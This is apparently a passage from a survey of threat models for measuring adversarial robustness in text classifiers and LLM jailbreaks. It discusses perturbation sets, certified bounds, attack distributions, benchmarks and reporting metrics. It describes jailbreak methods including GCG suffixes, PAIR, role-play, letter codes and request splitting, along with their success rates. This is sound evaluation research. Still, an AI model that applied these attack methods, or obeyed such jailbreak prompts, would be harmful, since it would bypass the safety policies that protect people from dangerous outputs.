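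Each list of replacements for a word holds up to eight of its neighbours in a vector space that keeps antonyms apart. A small language model then removes replacements that would make the sentence much less probable.

A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has $5^{20}$ variants, or about $10^{14}$. Testing a million per second would take three years. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used are longer, with a median of $10^{31}$ variants and a maximum of $10^{271}$. The set of variants is still easy to work with because the choices at different positions are independent. A program can draw a random member one word at a time and check whether a text belongs to the set by looking up each word.

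Repeatedly replacing a word with a similar one can change the meaning of the text, however. An earlier attack made its substitutions in sequence and could replace the same word more than once, so the text drifted from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues found that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, chains of neighbours connected 19,122 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". They therefore define every list of substitutes relative to the original sentence and forbid repeated substitutions. Of the words outside that group, 79% have no permitted neighbour, so the attacker cannot change them. The set also excludes any change to word order or sentence length.

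### Character edits

Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. A tester can permit every text within *k* edits of the original. For a sentence of 100 characters and an alphabet of 95, one edit can produce about 19,000 texts. Replacing exactly five characters can produce $\binom{100}{5}\times 94^5$ texts, or about $5.5\times10^{17}$.

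A computer can calculate the edit distance between two texts exactly, but that distance is not a reliable measure of whether they mean the same thing. "The drug is now safe" and "The drug is not safe" are one edit apart, and a sentence full of typing errors may be many edits from the original and still be easy to read.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, measured the effect of permitting more alteration to a text. They trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They then used fixed rules to add typing errors to 1,000 sentences, making at least 100 variants of each sentence at each level of alteration.

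| Degree of alteration | Variants labelled correctly, on average | Sentences with every variant labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.2 | 73.5% | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 54.4% | 0.1% |

This is a rare measurement of average and worst-case robustness on the same set of texts, although the worst case covers only the variants that the program generated. At the lightest level, the classifier is right about nine variants in ten, yet about two thirds of the sentences have at least one variant that it gets wrong. If each variant had failed independently with a probability of 10%, the classifier would have been right about all 100 variants for almost no sentence, so the failures must be concentrated in certain sentences. At the heaviest level, the classifier does little better than chance. Part of that decline comes from the variants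 themselves, because people found that heavier alteration usually made them less valid.

### Paraphrases above a similarity threshold

Synonyms and typing errors cover few of the ways in which people reword things. To include whole paraphrases, a tester can use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector *e(x)*, and permit every text whose vector points in nearly the same direction:

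$$\Delta(x)=\{x' : \cos\bigl(e(x),e(x')\bigr)\ge\tau\}.$$

Nobody can list this set or give a formula for its size, which depends on the encoder and on the maximum length of the text. In practice, a tester generates paraphrases with a program and discards those that score below τ. The remaining paraphrases reflect what that program tends to write and may miss large parts of the set.

The similarity score is also only a proxy for whether two texts mean the same thing. Morris and colleagues report that, on a standard benchmark, the scores correlate with human ratings at 0.782 for one popular encoder and 0.865 for a later one. These correlations are high, but an attack selects for sentences on which the encoder and a human reader disagree. In a long text, changing one word may barely move the vector while reversing the conclusion.

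Thresholds can also exclude texts that should count. Chen and colleagues note that a similarity or fluency filter might discard a film review with two ordinary typing errors, although real users often write like that. When they compared such filters with human judgements, none of the usual scores (sentence similarity, grammar and fluency) consistently separated valid variants from invalid ones. The amount of alteration was more reliable, so they give more weight to results at light alteration than at heavy alteration.

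### How often automatic attacks change the meaning

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label. Both are supposed to preserve the text's meaning. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and a human reader might well have labelled the new text negative too.

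Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the minimum. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found additional errors in 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of GeneticAttack's. They then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning. The new rules required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, plus a grammar check. The target was BERT, another widely used language model, trained as a classifier for each of five datasets.

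| Dataset | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Attack success, original rules | Attack success, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
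| MNLI (inference between sentences) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The classifiers were the same in both tests, so the whole difference comes from the definition of the perturbation set. The lower rates may understate the true rates for meaning-preserving changes, because a threshold of 0.98 also excludes many good paraphrases. But the original rates were due more to TextFooler's loose rules than to weaknesses in BERT.

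The same problem had distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler allowed word similarity as low as 0.5, while GeneticAttack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, GeneticAttack's method succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% under the loose rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones), but it needed at least 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

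In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) filtered attacks on a larger scale. They applied 14 attack methods to five language tasks and ran the automatically generated results through several checks. On average, the checks rejected 85.8% of the successful attacks on sentiment classification and 96.1% of those on detecting duplicate questions. The researchers write that around 90% of the examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

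The paper's own breakdown does not support such a strong statement. Automatic checks removed 60 to 80% of the examples because they failed to fool other models or changed more than 15% of the words. An attack that works on only one model can still preserve the meaning. Five annotators then labelled each remaining example. Of these examples, 30 to 40% failed because fewer than four annotators agreed on a label, and another 20 to 30% failed because the annotators agreed on a different label from the original. At the middle of each range, the automatic checks would remove 700 of 1,000 successful attacks, disagreement would remove 105 and a changed label would remove 75, leaving 120. The annotators therefore rejected about 60% of the examples they labelled, and a clear change of label accounts for less than half of those rejections.

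Chen and colleagues got worse results when they asked annotators directly whether adversarial texts were valid. The annotators accepted only 25.5% of the texts from an attack that picks replacement words based on the context, 20.0% from one that uses synonyms and 31.5% from one that adds typing errors. The percentages differ between studies because the attacks and standards differ, but in each study people rejected a large share of the texts that the attacks relied on.

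Attacks search for texts that change the classifier's label, and changing a text's meaning is an easy way to do that. Texts with changed meanings can also inflate the failure count when a tester draws variants at random. Suppose that 1% of a perturbation set has a different true label, that the classifier correctly changes its label on all of those, and that it makes a mistake on 0.5% of the others. Among 10,000 random variants, a program that counts every changed label would record about 150 failures, but only about 50 would be errors. If the classifier's real error rate were one in a million, nearly every recorded failure would be a correct answer. The splitting method for rare failures in images would have the same problem with text, because it would concentrate on texts whose true label had changed and which don't belong in the set.

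### What has to stay fixed in a jailbreak

All of these tests check whether the correct label has stayed the same, but a jailbreak has no correct label. The attacker wants the model to fulfil a particular base request and may write any text that helps.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) had already sorted attackers by how freely they can choose their input. The strictest rules give the attacker an example and allow only changes that a person cannot detect. Looser rules allow visible changes that preserve the content. For example, an attacker can crop a pirated broadcast of a boxing match to get it past a copyright filter, because viewers don't mind the cropping. Other attackers may write any input that looks normal, or any input that carries a certain payload, such as malware that must still run. The loosest rules allow any input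 at all.

Research on image classifiers mostly used the strictest rules or nearly the strictest. A jailbreak is closer to the attack with a payload, where the payload is the attacker's goal. The perturbation set becomes any prompt meant to achieve that goal, including prompts that use role-play, other languages, codes or long conversations, with no natural limit on length. The attacker is usually also the user, so the prompt doesn't have to avoid a third person's suspicion.

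The payload rule is hard to turn into a test. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreaking attack as a procedure that turns a malicious input into another "with the same intent". In their formula, though, nothing compares the two inputs. The judge *J* receives the model's answer and the original request:

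$$J\bigl(M(x_{\text{jailbreak}}),\,x_{\text{malicious}}\bigr)=1.$$

If a rewritten prompt has drifted to a milder question, the answer should fail this test because it does not fulfil the original request. Because the test checks the meaning of the answer instead of the prompt, the tester does not have to decide whether a strange prompt "means the same" as the base request, but the result depends even more on the judge.

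Some cases also remain unsettled. Rando and colleagues mention attackers who split a harmful request into several harmless questions. No single prompt then obviously pursues the request, although the answers together may fulfil it. The judge may also accept the trivial attack of asking the model to repeat a harmful passage. To exclude it, the tester has to compare the output with what the attacker already knew.

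Another approach is to list attack procedures and leave the texts undefined. Maloyan writes robustness as

$$\mathrm{AdvRobustness}(f)=1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak{A}}\mathrm{Risk}(a,f),$$

where $\mathfrak{A}$ is the family of admissible attacks and the supremum picks out the one with the highest risk for model *f*. A family can be small enough to test completely, like the 36 settings of the letter-code attack that Maple and colleagues tried. But the score then depends on who compiled the list. If the worst attack on it has a risk of 10%, the model scores 0.9, and adding one new method with a risk of 80% lowers the score to 0.2 without any change to the model.

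### Added suffixes

Some jailbreak research defines the set of attacks exactly, as every text formed by appending a fixed number of tokens, *l*, to an unchanged base request. With a vocabulary *V*, the set has $|V|^l$ members. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, this is about $10^{102}$.

The best-known method for searching this set is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses the model's gradients to suggest token swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that HotFlip, an earlier attack on text classifiers, also used gradients to choose its swaps. The paper argues that research on different applications has become too separate, given how much the attacks on them have in common.

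A program can sample 20-token suffixes as easily as it can sample pixels, and the original request is always present. The set of possible suffixes is very large, but nearly all of them are gibberish, and the set leaves out any attack that rewords the request or puts a story in front of it. The set also depends on the target model, since models divide text into tokens differently and the same string may be 20 tokens for one model but not for another. Keeping the request intact does not guarantee that the prompt is still an attempt to get it answered, because a suffix could tell the model to disregard everything before it and write a poem.

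### Texts below a perplexity limit

Boreiko and colleagues wanted one rule for suffixes, rewrites and added stories, so that testers could compare different attacks on equal terms. They permit any prompt that could plausibly occur in ordinary text. They measure plausibility by perplexity, which is high when many of a text's tokens are improbable given the tokens before them.

They count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens (a bigram) occurs in a collection of one trillion tokens from the web, books, code and other sources. The probability of a token *w* after a token *v* is the count of the pair divided by the count of *v*, with 1 added to the count of each pair so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. For a window of eight tokens, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

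$$\mathrm{PPL}=\Bigl(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\Bigr)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt belongs to the set if the perplexity of every such window stays below 38,276, a limit that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. This rule allows an occasional bizarre combination but not several close together. If six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. If two of the seven pairs have a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 52,000 and the window fails.

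The set is still enormous, though its size has no simple formula because the tokens permitted at each point depend on their neighbours. If each token had just 100 acceptable successors, there would be $10^{40}$ acceptable suffixes of 20 tokens.

A language model could also supply the probabilities, and would judge fluency better. Boreiko and colleagues chose simple counts because a rule based on the target model's own perplexity would give every target a different perturbation set. Attacks would also need more computation. On Llama 2 7B, their best attack succeeded on 62% of 50 requests under either rule, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used the model's own perplexity. A tester with limited computation could therefore see fewer attacks succeed under that rule and wrongly conclude that the model is more robust.

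They ran five attacks on ten models with 300 harmful requests, first without the limit and then with each attack adapted to stay within it.

| Attack | What it changes | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | A suffix, inside a handwritten template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | A suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Text before the request | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | The whole request | 13% | 13% |
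| BEAST | A suffix | 10% | 10% |

The limit stopped PRS and GCG almost completely before the attacks were adapted to it. An adapted version of the most successful attack fell inside the permitted set and worked nearly as well as the original, but a tester who only replayed old attacks would have concluded that the attack lay outside the set.

The results depend on the choice of 38,276 as the limit. At a stricter limit, which would reject 5% of ordinary text, PRS had a success rate of only about 25% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% at the standard limit. "Ordinary" here also mostly means English. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the requests, the rule rejected 29.0% of them in German and 68.7% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. A prompt in plain Finnish would therefore often fall outside the set, even if it looked normal to a Finnish reader. Perplexity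 doesn't measure intent, so the rule also admits harmless text such as a soup recipe, and the tester still needs the judge to check the goal.

### Unlimited attackers or narrow sets

Rando and colleagues argue that these difficulties make attacks on language models a less clearly defined problem than attacks on images. Whether an image classifier's answer is wrong depends on the input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack, so researchers needed to limit the changes and used the pixel limit to do so. A jailbreak's output is forbidden whatever the input, so the problem itself doesn't suggest a limit. Without one, researchers have no common measure of an attacker's strength, and a defence that resists one team's attacks may be untested against another's.

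An unlimited set also removes a useful check. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker with no limit on pixel changes should always defeat an image classifier, since the attacker can simply swap in another picture. If such an attack fails, the tester knows the attack is faulty. Attacks on language models are already unlimited, but automatic ones still often failed when the paper was written. A low success rate could therefore mean a robust model or a poor search, and the tester had no simple way to tell which.

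Rando and colleagues discuss the reply that researchers have finally taken on the real problem, because the pixel limit was always artificial. Gilmer and colleagues had complained in 2018 that defences against tiny perturbations did not correspond to any specific security concern, since few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible. On this view, limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length would be a step backwards. Some researchers even consider jailbreaks the simpler problem, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, whereas an image classifier must still answer "guacamole" when shown guacamole. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in too many ways for such a ban to be easy to define or test.

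They accept that open-ended attacks are valuable for showing that a deployed system has a serious weakness, but for scientific progress they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, as do Schwinn and colleagues. Synonym substitution is one such problem, and its formal definition makes it possible to prove that a model is robust. Jia and colleagues do this with interval bound propagation. For each position in a sentence, they find the smallest box that contains the vectors of all permitted words, then calculate, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on the values that any input from these boxes could produce. If the correct label scores highest even in the least favourable case, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction. The proof covers all $10^{31}$ variants without testing them one by one.

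This gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from an attack. The results below are for one type of network on 1,000 film reviews.

| Training | Proven robust accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With four random variants of each review | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To improve the proven bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |

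For the last network, the worst case over an extremely large set is known to within a percentage point. The proofs for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack took over three hours. But the method is precise only for a network trained to suit it. For the network trained on random variants, the worst case could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Training a network to suit the method also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

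The bounds become looser as networks get deeper, so later researchers looked for other methods. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) substitutes synonyms at random many times and derives a guarantee from the statistics of the predictions. This requires only the classifier's outputs and works for BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) first converts the text into a vector with a small network, to which the interval method still applies, and then adds random noise to the vector. It proves 76.5% robust accuracy on film reviews. Work on guarantees for word substitution continued with *S-GBT* (2026), and guarantees also exist for limited edits and added suffixes. The synonym methods prove only that a label stays the same, so they don't cover free-form answers whose harmfulness a judge has to assess.

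Rando and colleagues call robustness within the pixel limit necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general, and the same is true of robustness to a narrow set of texts. A model that fails on some synonym substitution also fails on every larger set that contains that substitution, but a model that does well on the narrow set may still fail on other texts in the larger one.

This reasoning applies only to the worst case. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 texts in a narrow set succeed as attacks, and the tester adds 9,000 texts that never do. The worst case is unchanged, but the share of successful texts falls from 10% to 1%. If the 9,000 new texts all succeeded, the share would rise to 91%. A probability measured on a narrow set is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability for a larger one. Even within a single set, the probability depends on how much weight the tester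 gives each text.

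## Choosing a probability distribution over the attacks

Testers of image classifiers usually sample perturbations uniformly, so they measure the share of the perturbation set that causes an error. For text, the number that uniform sampling gives has little relevance to attacks.

Nearly all possible 20-token suffixes are gibberish and rarely have any effect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that inserting 10% more characters at random into suffixes from working jailbreaks, or overwriting a block 10% as long as the suffix, cut their success rate to below 1%. If most texts this close to a working attack fail, a string drawn without reference to any attack is even less likely to work. A tester who drew suffixes uniformly at random would mostly measure how the model answers the base request followed by noise.

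The tester therefore has to put nearly all the probability on a tiny part of the set of attacks. The set does not determine which part, and the choice strongly affects the measured robustness.

### The probabilistic threat model

Formally, the probabilistic threat model that Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to write down is a triple $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$:

- The success criterion $s(R;P)$ is 1 if answer *R* to base request *P* is a behaviour the developer does not want, and 0 otherwise. It stands for the correct verdict, such as an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks a company's policy.
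- The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives the probability of each base request.
- The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's method, resources, information and constraints.

$\mathcal{D}$ describes what attackers want. How they try to get it belongs to the conditions, which also settle, for example, whether the attacker can develop attacks on the target itself or only on a different model. A tester who wants an average over attacks has to add an attack distribution $\mathcal{A}$ to these conditions. The estimand is then

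$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\bigl[q(P,a)\bigr],$$

where $q(P,a)$ is the elicitation probability, with *s* as the test of success.

A precise threat model can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as a success, a criterion that is clear but unrelated to safety. They also found a mismatch between requests and goals in a large published comparison of jailbreaks. Its 160 base requests were supposed to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but many were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even without an attack, compliance rates ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and reached 94% in some categories. For the ten requests about political activities, the comparison reported a success rate above 80% against GPT-3.5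 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly permitted, so the reported rate is weak evidence about whether the models enforce the policy.

### How far the choice can move the result

Rajput and Subramanyam (2026), in *SALSA*, state a general limit: the success rates under two attack distributions cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between them. In symbols,

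$$|\alpha_{\mathcal{A}}-\alpha_{\mathcal{B}}|\;\le\;\frac12\sum_{a}\bigl|\mathcal{A}(a)-\mathcal{B}(a)\bigr|.$$

The right-hand side is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a tester's distribution misplaces 10% of the weight relative to the attackers' real distribution, the measured rate is off by at most 10 percentage points.

An error of up to 10 percentage points may be acceptable when the measured rate is 40%, but not when it is 0.01%, because the misplaced 10% of probability could consist of attacks that always work. To use this bound to claim that fewer than one in a million real attacks succeeds, a tester would need a distribution accurate to about one part in a million. The estimate can still be correct for the tester's stated distribution, but it might not apply to real attackers.

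The choice of distribution can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose that role-play attacks succeed 40% of the time on model A and 20% on model B, while encoded requests succeed 10% of the time on A and 30% on B. With equal weights, both models have a success rate of 25%. B looks safer if three quarters of the weight goes to role-play (22.5%, against 32.5% for A), but A looks safer if three quarters goes to encoded requests (17.5%, against 27.5% for B).

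### Random edits

The closest equivalent to pixel noise that a person could type is a random change to the characters of a prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) represents this as a distribution $\mathbb{P}_q(P)$ over edited versions of a prompt *P*. One form of the distribution replaces *q*% of the characters, chosen at random, and another replaces a consecutive block of that length. The distribution comes from SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several edited copies of each prompt and takes a majority vote, so the defender adds the noise, rather than the attacker.

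Anyone can reproduce such a distribution with a few lines of code, and its exact definition makes it suitable for formal guarantees. It also matches a real attack, the Best-of-N jailbreak, which, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, applies a new random perturbation to the prompt at every attempt. But random edits never produce a story, an argument or a false claim of authority, so they leave out much of what attackers write. The tester also has to choose *q*, which has no natural value.

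*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) instead adds noise to a model's input vectors, which is closer to pixel noise. However, large amounts of noise turn many answers into nonsense, and only someone who runs the model can add it.

### Prompts written by another model

A second language model can write attacks that read like ordinary text, as in PAIR, where the attacker model follows a template. The tester can sample as many of these prompts as the computing budget allows, and the prompts can include the stories and arguments that random edits miss.

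The resulting distribution depends on the attacker model and the wording of the template, and changing either one changes the probabilities of the attacks in ways that are hard to describe. PAIR's attacker model also revises its prompts based on the target's answers, so each target gets a different distribution of attacks. This is realistic, since human attackers revise their prompts too, but it makes targets harder to compare, because a difference in their results may come partly from the different prompts they received.

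### Logged user traffic

A tester can take the weights from records of real use instead of guessing them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI replays earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new model before releasing it. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying information and tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

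The main evidence for replaying traffic comes from a test on GPT-5.4, which covered behaviours whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. According to a summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed traffic predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately challenging prompts predicted it 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Prompts written to be difficult can therefore be a poor guide to how often a model fails in ordinary use.

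Most users never attempt a jailbreak. The rate of successful jailbreaks in traffic is the share of conversations that contain an attack multiplied by the success rate of those attacks. A rate of one in 100,000 could mean that one conversation in 1,000 contains an attack and 1% of attacks succeed, or that one conversation in 100,000 contains an attack and every attack succeeds. In the second case, 1.3 million conversations would contain about 13 attacks, too few to learn much from.

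The study also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, all API traffic, and users who had not agreed to share their data. These exclusions may well leave out someone planning a serious attack. People also wrote the prompts in past traffic for older models, and attackers can change their methods when a new model appears. As OpenAI acknowledges, outside evaluators generally cannot see such data, so few people could check a distribution built from it.

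### A grid of attack settings

Most jailbreak methods have settings, such as the template, the number of rounds or the type of code. A tester can list the possible values, form every combination, and sample from the resulting grid. The tester then knows exactly which attacks the distribution contains, but still has to choose how much probability to give each combination.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the weights given to different attacks matter. The researchers, at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, collected 67 jailbreak techniques that can combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, spread evenly over the 23 techniques that carry the harmful request. An experienced tester then built another 500 by hand from the same techniques, also spread evenly over those 23, but was free to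 choose what to combine them with. The researchers counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of misuse, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

| Model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
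| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both samples used the same models and techniques and differed only in the weights given to the techniques. The share of universal jailbreaks rose 12-fold for Grok 4.5 and 26-fold for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger numbers came from weights that one person chose from experience, and another expert would have chosen different ones.

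The ranking of the success rates differed much less between the two samples than the rates themselves did. Across the ten combinations of these two models and the five areas, the average rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. In this test, random sampling was therefore a good guide to where a skilled attacker would succeed most often, though it predicted the actual success rates poorly. Both samples exclude attacks that adapt to the target's answers, so the agreement may not hold for such attacks.

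Equal weights on a grid favour complicated attacks. With 21 optional additions to an attack, about 2.1 million combinations are possible, and only 232 of them use two additions or fewer. A tester who weights them equally will almost never try the simple attacks that most people would start with.

### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

A grid produces many success rates, but papers often headline only one. Maple and colleagues argue that researchers should report the whole distribution. They mention an attack that hides requests in computer code. Its success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when its designers switched from Python to Go. They propose that a paper report the success rate for every setting tested, along with the best rate, the mean, and two other measures.

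The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best setting and the mean, as a fraction of the best:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{Best ASR}-\text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}.$$

It is 0 if all settings work equally well, and close to 1 if one setting works far better than nearly all the others. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of base requests that at least one setting breaks. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of settings, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the requests that setting *v* breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ all the requests, then

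$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\bigl|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathcal{S}(v)\bigr|}{|\mathcal{P}|}.$$

For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the grid has nine settings: three templates, each with up to one, two or three rounds of rewriting.

| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

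The highest of the nine rates is 69% and their mean is 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7)/69 = 0.425. The Union Coverage is 88%. Reporting only the 69% rate would overstate what a typical setting achieves and understate how many requests an attacker could break by trying several settings.

Bijection learning, the letter-code attack, has 36 settings, which combine six codes with six numbers of teaching examples. The codes leave between 0 and 26 letters unchanged. On Mistral-7B, the highest success rate is 81% and the mean is 15.94%, which gives a VSM of 0.803. The Union Coverage is 100%.

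Maple and colleagues argue for the VSM by comparing attacks. An attack with a best success rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean rate of 16%, while one with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean rate of 40%. The second attack is more dependable, although its best rate is lower.

This argument assumes the two grids are comparable, and the VSM depends heavily on what the grid contains. The codes that leave few letters unchanged rarely work on Mistral-7B. The following values, calculated from the published success rates, start with the six settings that leave all 26 letters unchanged and add the weaker codes one at a time.

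| Letters left unchanged | Settings | Best | Mean | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 6 | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 |
| 18 or more | 12 | 81% | 40.1% | 0.51 |
| 13 or more | 18 | 81% | 28.1% | 0.65 |
| 10 or more | 24 | 81% | 22.0% | 0.73 |
| 5 or more | 30 | 81% | 18.6% | 0.77 |
| 0 or more | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 |

The model and the best attack are the same in every row, yet the VSM more than quadruples. In general, adding *m* settings that never succeed to a grid of *n* settings raises a VSM of *V* to

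$$1-(1-V)\,\frac{n}{n+m},$$

which approaches 1 as *m* grows. PAIR shows the same effect. With only the three-round settings, the mean is 59% and the VSM is 0.145. Including the one-round and two-round settings nearly triples it to 0.425, although the Union Coverage is 88% either way. Maple and colleagues ask for a mean "under an explicit variant distribution", which is the right remedy, but in their own calculations they weight all settings equally and do not argue that attackers would choose them that way.

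Union Coverage doesn't depend on the weights, but it can only rise as the grid grows, partly because more attempts give more chances to succeed by luck. If each PAIR template broke requests independently at its measured rate, at least one of the three would break 49%, 79% and 93% of requests after one, two and three rounds. The observed figures are only slightly lower, at 48%, 75% and 88%. The templates may work on different requests, as Maple and colleagues believe, or three tries may simply succeed more often than one. Running the best template three times would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

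According to Maple and colleagues, the strongest objection is that the best rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that the best rate is meaningful and want to keep it, but they reply that it doesn't show whether an attack works consistently or only after a long search for good settings, and that it misses requests that only other settings break.

The reply is convincing for Union Coverage, because an attacker can try several settings and so can do better than the best single one. It is less convincing for the mean, which matters only for attackers who do not know which setting works best and who choose settings roughly as the grid weights them. The best rate is probably partly due to luck, because it is the highest of 36 measured rates, and Maple and colleagues picked the best setting on the same 100 requests that they used to report its success.

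The study covers two attack methods and three small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Maple and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models because running every setting on them would have cost too much. They also ran only one stream of PAIR attempts at a time, while the full method can run many in parallel.

### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, had to settle all of these questions for a public test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's design and first results. The benchmark was released in October 2026 and tests eight open-weight models with single text prompts. It has 264 base requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations.

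The team chose the attacks in four steps:

1. Sort known jailbreaks by how they work, using a taxonomy of eight categories that divide into 17 mechanisms. Each attack belongs to exactly one mechanism.
2. Take twelve attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, with at least one from each category.
3. Try the documented settings of each attack on about 15 development requests and three models, and keep the settings that succeed most often.
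4. Apply these attacks to the 264 base requests and give each attack about the same weight.

The team later dropped one attack because the automatic judge could not handle it, so each of the remaining eleven makes up about one eleventh of the results. The development requests are separate from the 264 base requests, so a choice that won by luck during development does not inflate the reported results. The team also tried to exclude from the test any model that had helped to create or tune an attack, but missed Qwen 2.5 7B, whose measured vulnerability may therefore be too high.

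This procedure gives an average over attacks, each at its strongest known setting, so the result is neither a typical attacker's success rate nor the worst case. The eleven attacks fall into seven categories, so some categories must count more than others. The taxonomy records how common each mechanism is in the evidence its makers collected, but the benchmark does not use these figures as weights. The figures partly reflect what people write about, which may differ from what attackers use. MLCommons keeps the exact attacks secret to stop developers from training on them and to limit misuse. Authorised reviewers can inspect them, but other readers know only the outline of the distribution.

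Every base request also goes to each model without an attack. Some models give unsafe answers to plain requests, and without this baseline a tester would credit those answers to the jailbreak. MLCommons had made the same point about version 0.5: to tell whether a jailbreak succeeded, a tester needs a standard set of requests that models refuse. The benchmark reports the difference as the Resilience Gap,

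$$\mathrm{RG}=\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}}-\mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}},$$

where NVR is the share of answers that do not violate the safety standard. If a model answers safely 95% of the time without attacks and 80% of the time under attack, its gap is 15 points.

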